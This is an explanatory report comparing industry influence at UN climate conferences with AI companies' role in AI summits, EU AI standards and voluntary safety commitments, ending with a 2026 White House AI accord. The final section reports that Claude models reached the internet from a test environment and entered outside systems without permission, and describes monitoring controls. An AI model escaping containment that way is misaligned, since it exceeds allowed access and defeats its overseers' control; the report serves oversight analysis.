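# Industry access to UN climate conferences and to AI governance forums

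## Climate conferences, AI forums and what capture means

Governments usually let an industry take some part in making the rules that govern it. Oil, gas and coal companies send people to the yearly UN climate conferences. AI developers send people to the international AI summits, to the committees that write European technical standards for AI, and to the talks behind the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms build into their products). Officials have a practical reason to allow this, since companies know things about their products that officials do not. Critics reply that companies use this access to weaken the rules or turn them against competitors. This argument has gone on for decades over the climate conferences, and the remedies that campaigners propose there might also apply to AI.

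### What a COP decides

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a 1992 treaty with 198 members, or Parties, nearly all of them states. They meet every year in a Conference of the Parties, or COP. COP30 took place in Belém, Brazil, in 2025 and COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. UNFCCC is also the name of the treaty's secretariat, which registers everyone who attends. At a COP, governments review how they are carrying out the treaty and make decisions to advance that work. According to the UNFCCC's (2025) guide for the people who chair the talks, these decisions set out agreed measures, adopt guidelines and work programmes, and create or change institutions. The decisions are addressed to governments, so a COP can call on states to move away from fossil fuels but cannot order an oil company to do anything.

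COP decisions vary in how far they bind even governments. The legal commentator Lucas Carlos Lima identifies three ways in which the International Court of Justice, in a 2025 advisory opinion, found that a decision can matter in law. A treaty may expressly give the COP power to bind its members on a particular point. A decision may show that the Parties substantially agree on how to read the treaty, and so guide its interpretation. It may also help to identify customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Much of the rest of what COPs decide is political signalling.

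Governments take nearly all these decisions by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. Before the first COP in 1995, oil-exporting countries opposed draft rule 42, which would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Donor and developing countries also disagreed about voting on money. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) explains that the conference still applies its draft rules without the voting rule. Votes remain possible on a few matters, such as electing officers or amending the treaty, but they are extremely rare.

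Consensus means that no Party formally objects at the moment of adoption, even if some dislike parts of the text. The rule is not always applied strictly. At Cancún in 2010, the president of the conference overruled an objection from Bolivia and declared the text adopted.

Because COP31 had no voting rule, it ended without a cover decision, the overarching text that carries a conference's political message. This had not happened since 2009. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 Parties, including the EU, refused to accept a text that left them out. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. Their account, written for the advocacy organisation Third World Network,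 rests partly on unnamed sources. They dispute the figure of 130 and count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the EU's demand. The two accounts do not disagree about how the text failed. Governments did adopt decisions on other items, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes several of them as fairly limited or procedural.

Consensus makes it easier for a company to block a sentence than to add one, because blocking may take only one government that will object and hold out, while adding requires every government to let the sentence through.

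Companies have no vote or seat of their own at UN climate conferences. Their staff can attend as observers nominated by an admitted organisation, such as a business association, or on a badge from a government. The next section covers these routes and the disputed counts of who uses them. Observers may attend plenary meetings unless a third of the Parties object. They can usually sit in on contact groups, where delegates negotiate a particular agenda item, but a single Party can keep them out of informal consultations, and the small drafting meetings are closed to them. They may speak after governments if time remains and no Party objects. These limits don't apply to company employees on a government's delegation, who have the same access to meetings as other delegates.

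Industry influence may also occur outside the conference venue. The UNFCCC's *Observer Handbook for COP 30* (2025) tells newcomers that most of the real decision-making happens in national capitals, where governments fix their positions, and that negotiators arrive with very little freedom to change them.

### The three AI forums

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. A fifth will follow in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summits are not held under a treaty. Governments and international organisations decide whether to endorse a non-binding closing declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund as endorsing the New Delhi declaration, but no companies. The initiatives in the declaration are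 voluntary. Companies make their pledges separately. At Seoul, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover testing, security and published plans for severe risks but give no regulator the power to penalise companies that fall short. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil-society tracker that counted six signatories as fully compliant after the deadline, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

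Harmonised standards have much more legal force. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee it. The European Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to specify what this means in tests and paperwork, and their joint committee, JTC 21, prepares the drafts. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations, which vote on the finished text. Companies don't vote, but their employees may be among the experts who draft it. The Commission then decides whether to publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once it does, Article 40 of the Act gives products that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must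 start from the assumption that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is optional, but a company that doesn't use it has to prove compliance some other way, which is usually more expensive and less certain. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in a dispute about building materials that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

The code of practice concerns a different set of duties, which the AI Act places on model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the EU market. All providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The code, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these rules, ran the drafting, and independent experts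 chaired it. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives then judged the code adequate. Signing is voluntary. Signatories may rely on the code to show that they meet their duties until harmonised standards exist for them, while other providers must show the Commission other adequate means of complying. Because the duties are binding whether or not a provider signs, softer wording in the code can benefit a company in a way that softer wording in a summit declaration may not.

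### Capture, lobbying and expertise

Capture is the steering of rules or rule-makers towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. Not all scholars require a move away from the public interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. That definition would include a trade association persuading a ministry to abandon a plain error. The definition in *Brainrot* (2026) is narrower and closer to the one used here: regulation has to move away from the public interest and towards particular groups. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also require the shift to be consistent or repeated and to result from the industry's own intent and action.

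Capture is a result that lobbying may or may not produce. Companies, trade unions, churches and environmental groups all lobby, and even a company that lobbies hard may lose. Capture can also occur with little visible lobbying, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that it need not be corrupt. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) highlights a cultural form, in which an industry's view of a problem comes to dominate among its regulators. Capture does not always weaken rules, because a large company may prefer a strict rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

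Expertise is harder to separate from capture. Officials who know they lack technical knowledge turn to people who have it, and in AI those people often work for the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. An engineer's warning that a test does not work can be both true and convenient for the employer. Giving that warning is legitimate, but relying on it becomes a problem when officials cannot check it or do not hear from anyone who would want to check it.

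Two further words need fixed meanings. Access is the chance to be present, see drafts or speak to those who decide. Influence is a change in the result. Between a company's arrival at a forum and a finding of capture lie four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **Presence.** People who work for the industry, or whom it pays, take part in the forum. A list of participants can establish this, if it records employers honestly.
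2. **Access to the deciding stage.** They reach the meeting, the draft or the official that settles the point. Attendance at a side event is not enough.
3. **Change in the text.** The rule comes out differently from how it would have done without them. Successive drafts help here, but a change that matches a company's request may have had other causes.
4. **Loss to the public interest.** The changed rule serves the public worse. This needs a benchmark, and the least arbitrary one is the purpose written into the treaty or law itself, though people will still disagree about how to apply it.

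Attendance alone does not show whether a company has captured a regulator. In an invented example, a port city drafts a rule requiring ferries to have a hull inspection every year, and a ferry company sends six employees to the hearings. They might sit in the public gallery while the harbour board decides elsewhere. They might meet the board, ask for an inspection every two years instead, and fail to persuade it. The board might agree because the employees have shown that sensors catch cracks sooner than inspectors do, and passengers end up safer. Or it might agree on the company's word alone, and cracks go unnoticed. The attendance list would show six company employees in all four cases. It would show none if the company had sent nobody and its owner had settled the matter with the mayor beforehand.

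Real cases are seldom so clear, and the fight over rule 42 is one of the better documented. According to Depledge, lobbyists with links to fossil-fuel and car companies advised the oil exporters who insisted on consensus, openly passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations during plenary meetings, and prompted repeated objections. This is good evidence that the lobbyists were present and had access to the deciding stage, but the evidence that they changed the outcome or that the public lost by it is weaker. The voting rule did fail, but oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose it, and the dispute over money was also an obstacle. Many observers believe that consensus has made climate agreements slower and weaker, which is plausible, but governments still adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without a voting rule.

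### Three remedies

A disclosure rule requires or asks participants to state whom they work for, who pays for them or what interests they hold. Since COP30, for example, the UNFCCC has invited but not required observers to name the source of their funding. A firewall keeps an industry, or people with a conflict of interest, out of some or all stages of rule-making. The chair of the talks before the first COP used one when he barred anyone without a government badge from the plenary floor. Structured consultation means taking evidence from all sides under fixed rules on who may speak, when, on which text and with what record. Only a firewall takes access away from companies. Disclosure is meant to change what others know about them, and structured consultation is meant to change whom else officials hear.

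## How fossil-fuel companies enter climate conferences and how they are counted

Anyone who wants to follow the negotiations at a COP needs a badge for the Blue Zone, the restricted part of the site that the UNFCCC manages. Companies cannot get badges of their own, so their staff need a nomination from a government, an association with observer status, or the host country. The UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025) lists 7,527 people at COP30 on Party badges, 8,979 on Party overflow badges, 9,433 with non-governmental organisations (a category that includes business associations) and 1,324 as guests of the host.

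### Four ways in

A Party badge makes its holder a member of a government's official delegation, with the same access to closed meetings as other delegates. Some governments give these badges to people from companies they own. At COP28 in Dubai, Grist found that more than a dozen members of Kuwait's delegation had ties to the state oil refiner, and that four members of Botswana's delegation had ties to a coal mine the government owns jointly with De Beers. But not every badge holder negotiates. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025) notes that some countries, including Brazil, give some of their Party badges to NGOs. Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* describes 339 fossil-fuel lobbyists at COP29 as registered state negotiators. That description is good evidence that they held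 Party badges, but weaker evidence that they spoke for a country.

Governments also give party overflow badges to people outside the core delegation. Accounts differ on what these badges allow. The Australian Government's *Party Overflow Badge FAQ* says that holders get a pink badge with the country's name (observers wear yellow) and can watch most negotiations as observers, but may not enter closed sessions or speak for Australia. An AFP report in Al-Monitor (2023) likewise says that overflow guests have less access to the talks than official delegates. But Sabido (2026), writing for a campaign coalition in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, says that overflow badges let oil and gas executives into private negotiating spaces and areas reserved for governments.

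The Australian account deserves more weight because it is more specific and comes from a government that issues the badges, but it covers only Australia's own guests, and other governments may be less strict. Even by that account, an overflow badge lets an executive spend two weeks in the same halls as the officials who invited them.

NGOs also want overflow badges. The UNFCCC limits how many people each observer organisation may bring, and when it cut the quotas of groups from rich countries for COP29, research organisations warned that more NGOs would turn to governments for passes. The research organisations feared that this would let governments control which NGOs could attend, according to Climate Home News' *Bigger share of COP29 badges for Global South NGOs upsets rich-country groups*.

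Oil companies' staff often get observer badges through trade associations. The best-known example is the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), which promotes carbon markets. A group of firms that included BP founded it in 1999. Its 116 delegates at COP28 included people from BP, Shell, TotalEnergies and Equinor, as well as Morgan Stanley, Volkswagen and the mining company Rio Tinto. ExxonMobil had at least 17 people at the same conference in the delegations of bodies such as the United States Council for International Business, according to Grist.

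Observers may be shut out of the smaller negotiating meetings, but a UNFCCC overview lists other things they do at a COP, including holding bilateral meetings with Parties, putting on side events and pressing governments for more ambitious outcomes. A trade association can also use bilateral meetings to argue for less ambitious outcomes.

The host country can also invite guests. The United Arab Emirates had 4,885 at COP28, including Darren Woods, the chief executive of ExxonMobil, and senior executives from the oilfield company Baker Hughes and Saudi Arabia's state energy company. Several people from Adnoc, the Emirati state oil company, were also guests, and Adnoc's head, Sultan Al Jaber, was president of the conference. UNFCCC's *Provisional list of registered participants* (2023) groups host-country guests with observers rather than government delegations. This suggests that a guest badge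 gives access to roughly the same meetings as an observer badge, though a guest who knows the conference president may have influence without attending them.

The mix of routes seems to change from year to year. Transparency International found that nearly 70% of the fossil-fuel lobbyists at COP29 held Party or overflow badges. For COP30, Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) counts about 599 lobbyists on overflow badges and 164 on government badges. If these groups do not overlap, they make up just under half of that year's total. Most of the others presumably came with associations.

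### Who counts as a lobbyist

Nearly all the widely quoted attendance figures come from Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO), a coalition of more than 450 organisations that want polluting industries kept out of the talks. Its researchers work from the provisional list of participants rather than observing delegates at the conference. The UNFCCC publishes this list as a COP opens, and it gives each person's name, employer and delegation. According to *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025), the team classifies the list line by line, runs a script to find lobbyists it identified in earlier years, and passes the results to fact-checkers.

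A delegate counts as a fossil-fuel lobbyist if either the employer or the organisation that provided the badge meets KBPO's definition. There are two main ways for an organisation to meet it:

- **Companies** qualify if they have significant business in exploring for, extracting, refining, trading or transporting fossil fuels, or in selling electricity made from them. This need not be their main business.
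- **Trade associations and similar bodies** qualify if fossil-fuel companies are significantly involved in their governance, as board members or corporate members. They also qualify if they publicly say that they represent the industry, or if they have recently lobbied for positions that favour it. Any one of these is enough.

The list usually excludes banks, law firms and consultancies, even those with many oil clients, if they can easily show that their clients come from a range of sectors, but it includes firms that work overwhelmingly for the fossil-fuel industry.

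"Lobbyist" therefore describes an affiliation. KBPO assumes that anyone who applies to attend a COP is trying to influence climate policy, and that people who work for a fossil-fuel organisation, or accept a badge from one, are doing so in its interests. It acknowledges that it cannot track what people do at the conference. Under these rules, a solar engineer who came on the badge of an association with oil companies on its board would count, but an oil company's outside lawyer listed under a large law firm would not.

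### The counts from COP26 to COP30

KBPO counted 503 fossil-fuel lobbyists at COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, 636 at COP27, 2,456 at COP28, 1,773 at COP29 and 1,602 at COP30. The number almost quadrupled between COP27 and COP28, but a large part of that increase may come from better records, because COP28 was the first conference to require participants to state whom they represented. *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks*, which Global Witness published for the coalition, says that many of the lobbyists this revealed would probably have attended earlier COPs unnoticed. COP28 was also far larger than previous conferences. The named lists for COP26 also left out people on overflow badges, according to Carbon Brief. Based on the rough totals in McSweeney (2022), *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP27?*, lobbyists made up about 1.3% of participants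 at COP26 and 1.9% at COP27, but these shares are probably too low because of the gaps in the records.

From COP28 onwards the records are good enough to compare shares, provided that the totals cover the same people, which those behind the published percentages don't always do. The usual figure for COP28 is 2.5%, or 2,456 of 97,372 registered participants, a total that includes 16,345 technical and support staff, volunteers, security guards and secretariat employees. The usual figure for COP29 is 3.4%, or 1,773 of 52,305. In UNFCCC's *Provisional list of registered participants* (2024), the full total is 66,778, including 14,473 support staff who are left out of the 52,305. Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29* compares 52,305 directly with 97,372, which makes the drop in attendance look larger than it was.

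The provisional UNFCCC list for COP30 had 56,118 people, including 13,948 support staff and 3,920 people from the media. The table uses three totals for each conference, all from the provisional lists that KBPO worked from.

| Conference | KBPO count | Share of everyone registered | Share without support staff | Share without support staff and media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP28 (2023) | 2,456 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
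| COP29 (2024) | 1,773 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| COP30 (2025) | 1,602 | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

The share rises in every column, so KBPO's statement that COP30 had the largest share of fossil-fuel lobbyists it had recorded does not depend on which total is used. The number of lobbyists fell in both years. The Independent's *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists* mistakenly reports a record number in Belém, when the record was for the share.

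The COP30 share is higher when calculated from the UNFCCC's final list of people who were issued a physical badge, excluding support staff and media. The list has 42,618 names. Removing 10,786 support staff and 2,452 media leaves 29,380 people, and 1,602 is about 5.5% of that number. Dividing 1,602 by the full list gives 3.8%, which matches the table only by coincidence, because the full list includes support staff.

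This figure assumes that every registered lobbyist attended. The 1,602 lobbyists come from the provisional list of people who registered, while the 29,380 comes from the final list, which leaves out the thousands who registered but did not turn up. If lobbyists dropped out at the same rate as other participants, about 1,230 of them attended and their share was 4.2%, the same as in the table. Without a count of lobbyists from the final list, 4.2% is the safer estimate of their share of attendees who were not there to report on the conference or run it.

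The rise between COP29 and COP30 also depends heavily on one organisation. KBPO counted 148 people from the International Chamber of Commerce at COP30. Carbon Brief gives the same number for the chamber's whole observer delegation, the largest of any NGO, so KBPO seems to have counted everyone in it, whoever employed them. At COP29, the chamber was not among KBPO's ten largest associations, the smallest of which had 10 people. Without the chamber's delegates, the COP30 share (support staff excluded) would be about 3.5%, against 3.4% at COP29. This somewhat overcorrects, because some of the 148 probably worked for oil or gas companies and would have been counted anyway.

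KBPO also says that at least 5,368 fossil-fuel lobbyists attended the talks between 2021 and 2024, in a release carried in Scoop's *Fossil Fuel Companies Attending Recent U.N. Climate Talks* (2025). This total is the sum of the four yearly counts, so it is better read as a number of registrations, since a person who registered every year would be counted four times. For the largest Western oil companies, the same release lists 37 people from Shell, 36 from BP, 32 from ExxonMobil and 20 from Chevron over the four years. Together they make up just over 2% of the 5,368, though the company totals leave out people who came through trade groups.

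### Why COP31 does not fit the series

For COP31 in November 2026, Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) published a different kind of count. *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) counts organisations, using scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates how companies and associations lobby on climate policy. KBPO found 103 organisations on the provisional list whose scores showed them obstructing climate policy or clearly out of line with it. The release lists 60 fossil-fuel groups, 16 financiers, 6 agriculture and food groups, 3 Big Tech groups and 20 cross-sector groups, which adds up to 105, and does not explain the difference.

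These organisations' delegates held 501 badges: 222 overflow, 203 NGO, 45 host-guest and 31 Party. The drop from 1,602 the previous year does not show that the industry stayed away, because the counting method changed. The new method excludes oil companies that have no InfluenceMap score or too good a score to be counted, and it includes banks that KBPO would previously have excluded. BNP Paribas, with 22 people, and HSBC, with 19, had two of the larger delegations. One of the few comparisons the new figures allow is for IETA, whose delegation fell from 60 at COP30 to 29.

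Two partial counts of fossil-fuel delegates at COP31 cover only four countries, so they do not give a total for the conference. Sabido found 72 in the delegations of Italy, France and Belgium, all on overflow badges. Transparency International linked 43 of the 218 business participants in Australia's delegation to the fossil-fuel sector, according to the news agency IANS.

Amazon sent 12 people to COP31 and is one of the three Big Tech groups in the count. It was included because of its record of lobbying on climate policy, not on AI. KBPO's earlier counts covered only fossil-fuel interests, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether Big Tech's presence has grown. Technology companies had attended before. At COP30, Carbon Brief found 13 people from TikTok and eight from YouTube who had registered as media.

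### Objections to the counts

The most common complaint is that KBPO's definition includes companies that few people would call fossil-fuel lobbyists. AFP's *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* (2025) found the carmaker Volkswagen and the shipping company Maersk on the COP30 list. It also found Ørsted, a Danish wind-power company that still trades gas, and EDF, a French company that generates most of its electricity in nuclear plants. The Venice Sustainability Foundation was listed because the Italian oil company Eni is a member. KBPO's list of the largest associations at COP30 includes Abeeólica, which represents Brazil's wind-power industry and had 60 people there.

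Patrick Galey of Global Witness, one of the analysts, told AFP that some names might look surprising but that the team had traced their links to fossil fuels from data and public sources. He said that a renewable-energy company owned by a fossil-fuel firm belongs on the list because it has to do what its parent wants. That argument is reasonable for subsidiaries, but it doesn't cover a wind company with a small gas-trading business, whose delegates might well want a faster move away from gas. The count is a more reliable measure of how many people had some tie to the industry than of how many were there to defend oil, gas and coal.

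People who attended on an association's badge but work for other organisations have also objected to being listed. KBPO replies that they chose to join the delegation publicly, and that associations that did not support fossil-fuel interests would not be on the list. The second point is doubtful, because an association can qualify through its corporate membership alone, even if it has no record of lobbying for the industry.

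The counts may also be too low, by an unknown amount, because KBPO can classify only people who state a relevant affiliation. Transparency International found that 6,209 participants at COP29, about 15%, disclosed none. More than 90% of them held national badges. At COP30, according to AFP, 54% of participants in national delegations either withheld their affiliation or chose a vague category such as "guest" or "other". Some of them may still be traceable, because the registration form asks separately for a person's employer and for their relationship to it.

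KBPO's comparisons with national delegations also need care. It said that fossil-fuel lobbyists at COP30 outnumbered every country's delegation except Brazil's, which had 3,805 people. Brazil's figure covers only Party badges, but KBPO counted lobbyists across all badge types. Some of those lobbyists were members of national delegations, so they appear on both sides of the comparison. The contrast with very small delegations still holds, since the ten most climate-vulnerable countries had 1,061 delegates between them, compared with the 1,602 people KBPO linked to the fossil-fuel industry.

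### The case for letting companies attend

Patrick Pouyanné, the chief executive of TotalEnergies, denied being a lobbyist when a Greenpeace activist confronted him in Belém. He said that he had come because he was invited, and that excluding companies would leave them in their corner producing oil. His argument against exclusion is stronger than his denial, because most people would call it lobbying when a chief executive who believes in dialogue with governments attends climate talks, whether or not it is harmful.

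Trade groups say they give their members a voice in complicated negotiations. Before COP28, the United States Council for International Business, whose members include Shell, BP and ExxonMobil, wrote to John Kerry, then the US climate envoy. It promised to engage constructively on how to measure and enforce companies' net-zero pledges, but warned that enforcement could discourage future voluntary pledges. Officials might need to hear this, since companies know best what would deter them, but a company that did not want to be held to its pledge would say the same thing.

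Brazil's COP30 presidency told The Independent that the move to a greener economy needs everyone to be involved, including business. The UNFCCC secretariat defended its record on transparency and said that national governments alone decide who is in their delegations. The secretariat describes its position accurately, but the question of industry access then falls to governments, which give out the badges with the best access.

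Christiana Figueres, a former head of the UNFCCC, argued for years that polluting industries should be part of the talks. Global Witness quotes her as since saying that the fossil-fuel industry should not be there if it attends only to obstruct. Applying that test requires evidence of what companies ask governments for during a COP, but the participant lists record only who the participants are and who nominated them.

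## What AI companies do at the AI summits

The host government of an AI summit invites AI companies by name, and they can sign their own commitments there. This is the main formal difference from a COP, where oil-company staff need a nomination from a government or an association, and the negotiated decisions address only governments. Companies also announce pledges on the sidelines of COPs, but those pledges are not part of the conference's decisions.

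Companies also have some control over the wording of the pledges they sign. Because a pledge is voluntary, a company can refuse to sign unless the wording changes, and a host that wants many signatories has a reason to accept softer text. Companies have no such leverage over a COP decision, though a government that shares their views may.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government drew up the guest list for the first summit. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's main planners, said about 100 people would attend, split roughly between cabinet ministers, chief executives of AI companies, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he attributed the small number to the size of the venue and the wish for a focused meeting, and said the list would be far shorter than a COP's.

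The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), gives organisations but not the people they sent. It has 40 industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 27 foreign governments and 7 multilateral organisations. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, and 34 were technology companies. The other six included trade bodies such as techUK.

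Industry made up a third of the organisations on the list, while the fossil-fuel industry made up about 4% of the people counted at COP30. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they count different things, but the difference in method alone cannot explain such a wide gap.

The list's categories are also loose. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, appears under academia and civil society, but six months later it signed the Seoul commitments as an AI developer. Cohere for AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere, is listed there too. The industry category includes EleutherAI and Apollo Research, which were non-profit research groups. About half of the 46 academic and civil-society bodies were universities or learned academies. A few, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, campaign for people whom AI systems may harm, but the list includes no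 trade unions.

According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Companies did not sign it, but four major developers agreed at the summit to let officials test their models before release. Before the summit, the UK government had also encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, a request it explains in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to testing had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

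### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, partly online. According to *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024), representatives of 20 governments, the European Commission and the UN took part, along with academic institutes, civil-society groups and companies including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind.

The leaders' session on the first day was much narrower. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU as agreeing to the declaration. The next day, ministers agreed to a separate statement, which is also a government document.

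The companies had their own document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

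The document has eight commitments. In outline, each signatory promised to:

- **Assess the risks** of its most capable models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **Set thresholds** beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it.
- **Decide in advance** what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.
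- **Report publicly** on how it was carrying this out.

Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework containing the thresholds and procedures in time for the next summit, in Paris.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below a set threshold as a strong pre-commitment. But the company chooses the threshold, measures its own model against it and judges whether the safeguards are enough. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes an exception to the reporting promise that lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company should still share more detail with trusted actors,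 including its home government.

Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over testing access. The department replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves and were a historic first.

### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The companies' promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. The tracker that the ITU cites judged fewer than half of the original signatories fully compliant, but counts of published frameworks are somewhat more favorable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published one by May 2025. The number was apparently still 12 in November 2025, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework, including all three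 of the Chinese companies it names: Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

The Paris deadline may still have had some effect. More than half of the frameworks were new in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If the counts cover the same companies, most of the frameworks appeared in the five months around the summit, and then companies stopped publishing them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who inside it is responsible. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%,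 which means much of the shortfall comes from practices that at least one developer has already adopted.

SaferAI based the criteria for these scores on established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power rather than the Seoul text, so a company could score poorly without breaking any promise it made at Seoul. The scores also cover what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. But one finding bears directly on the commitments. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. It's hard to see how an outsider could tell when a model had crossed such a threshold.

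Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tend to keep discretion over the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. Several measure risk relative to what competitors are doing, which could let standards fall across the industry. Some revised frameworks had weaker or vaguer commitments than earlier versions. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is a sensible correction or a retreat from the original commitment.

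There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks in practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* says this often remains unclear, and that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission outside reviews. Companies have kept earlier voluntary pledges unevenly. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that they did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model.

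Lawmakers have since begun to build on the frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law makes published promises harder to ignore, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

### Paris, February 2025, and New Delhi, February 2026

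France gave outside groups a more formal role than Britain had, setting up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) says that the effect of these bodies varied and that access to the main summit was restricted.

India opened its summit much more widely. The public could attend, the government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, and civil-society organisations could apply to hold official sessions. More than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments attended one event that Hickok and colleagues helped organise. However, on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, the organisers kept civil society out, while heads of state and senior executives attended.

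Being able to attend the summit therefore did not mean being able to reach the leaders. A researcher could attend the New Delhi summit for days, and speak at it, without being in the room on the day the heads of government were there. COP observers have a similar complaint about the small drafting meetings, but those meetings also exclude ordinary observers from companies, whereas in New Delhi the executives were in the room with the leaders.

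### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, outside the summit series, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord is the furthest that companies have gone in committing themselves directly to a government. The signatory companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

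*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up under the Accord. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor also assesses them, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

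Recent incidents at AI companies prompted the clause about computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have written the first draft of Trump's AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to him. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he discussed it with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, then with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He circulated a draft before a White House lunch, and Huang helped to gather support among the guests. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom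 said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text. All of these sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news organisations reported much the same story.

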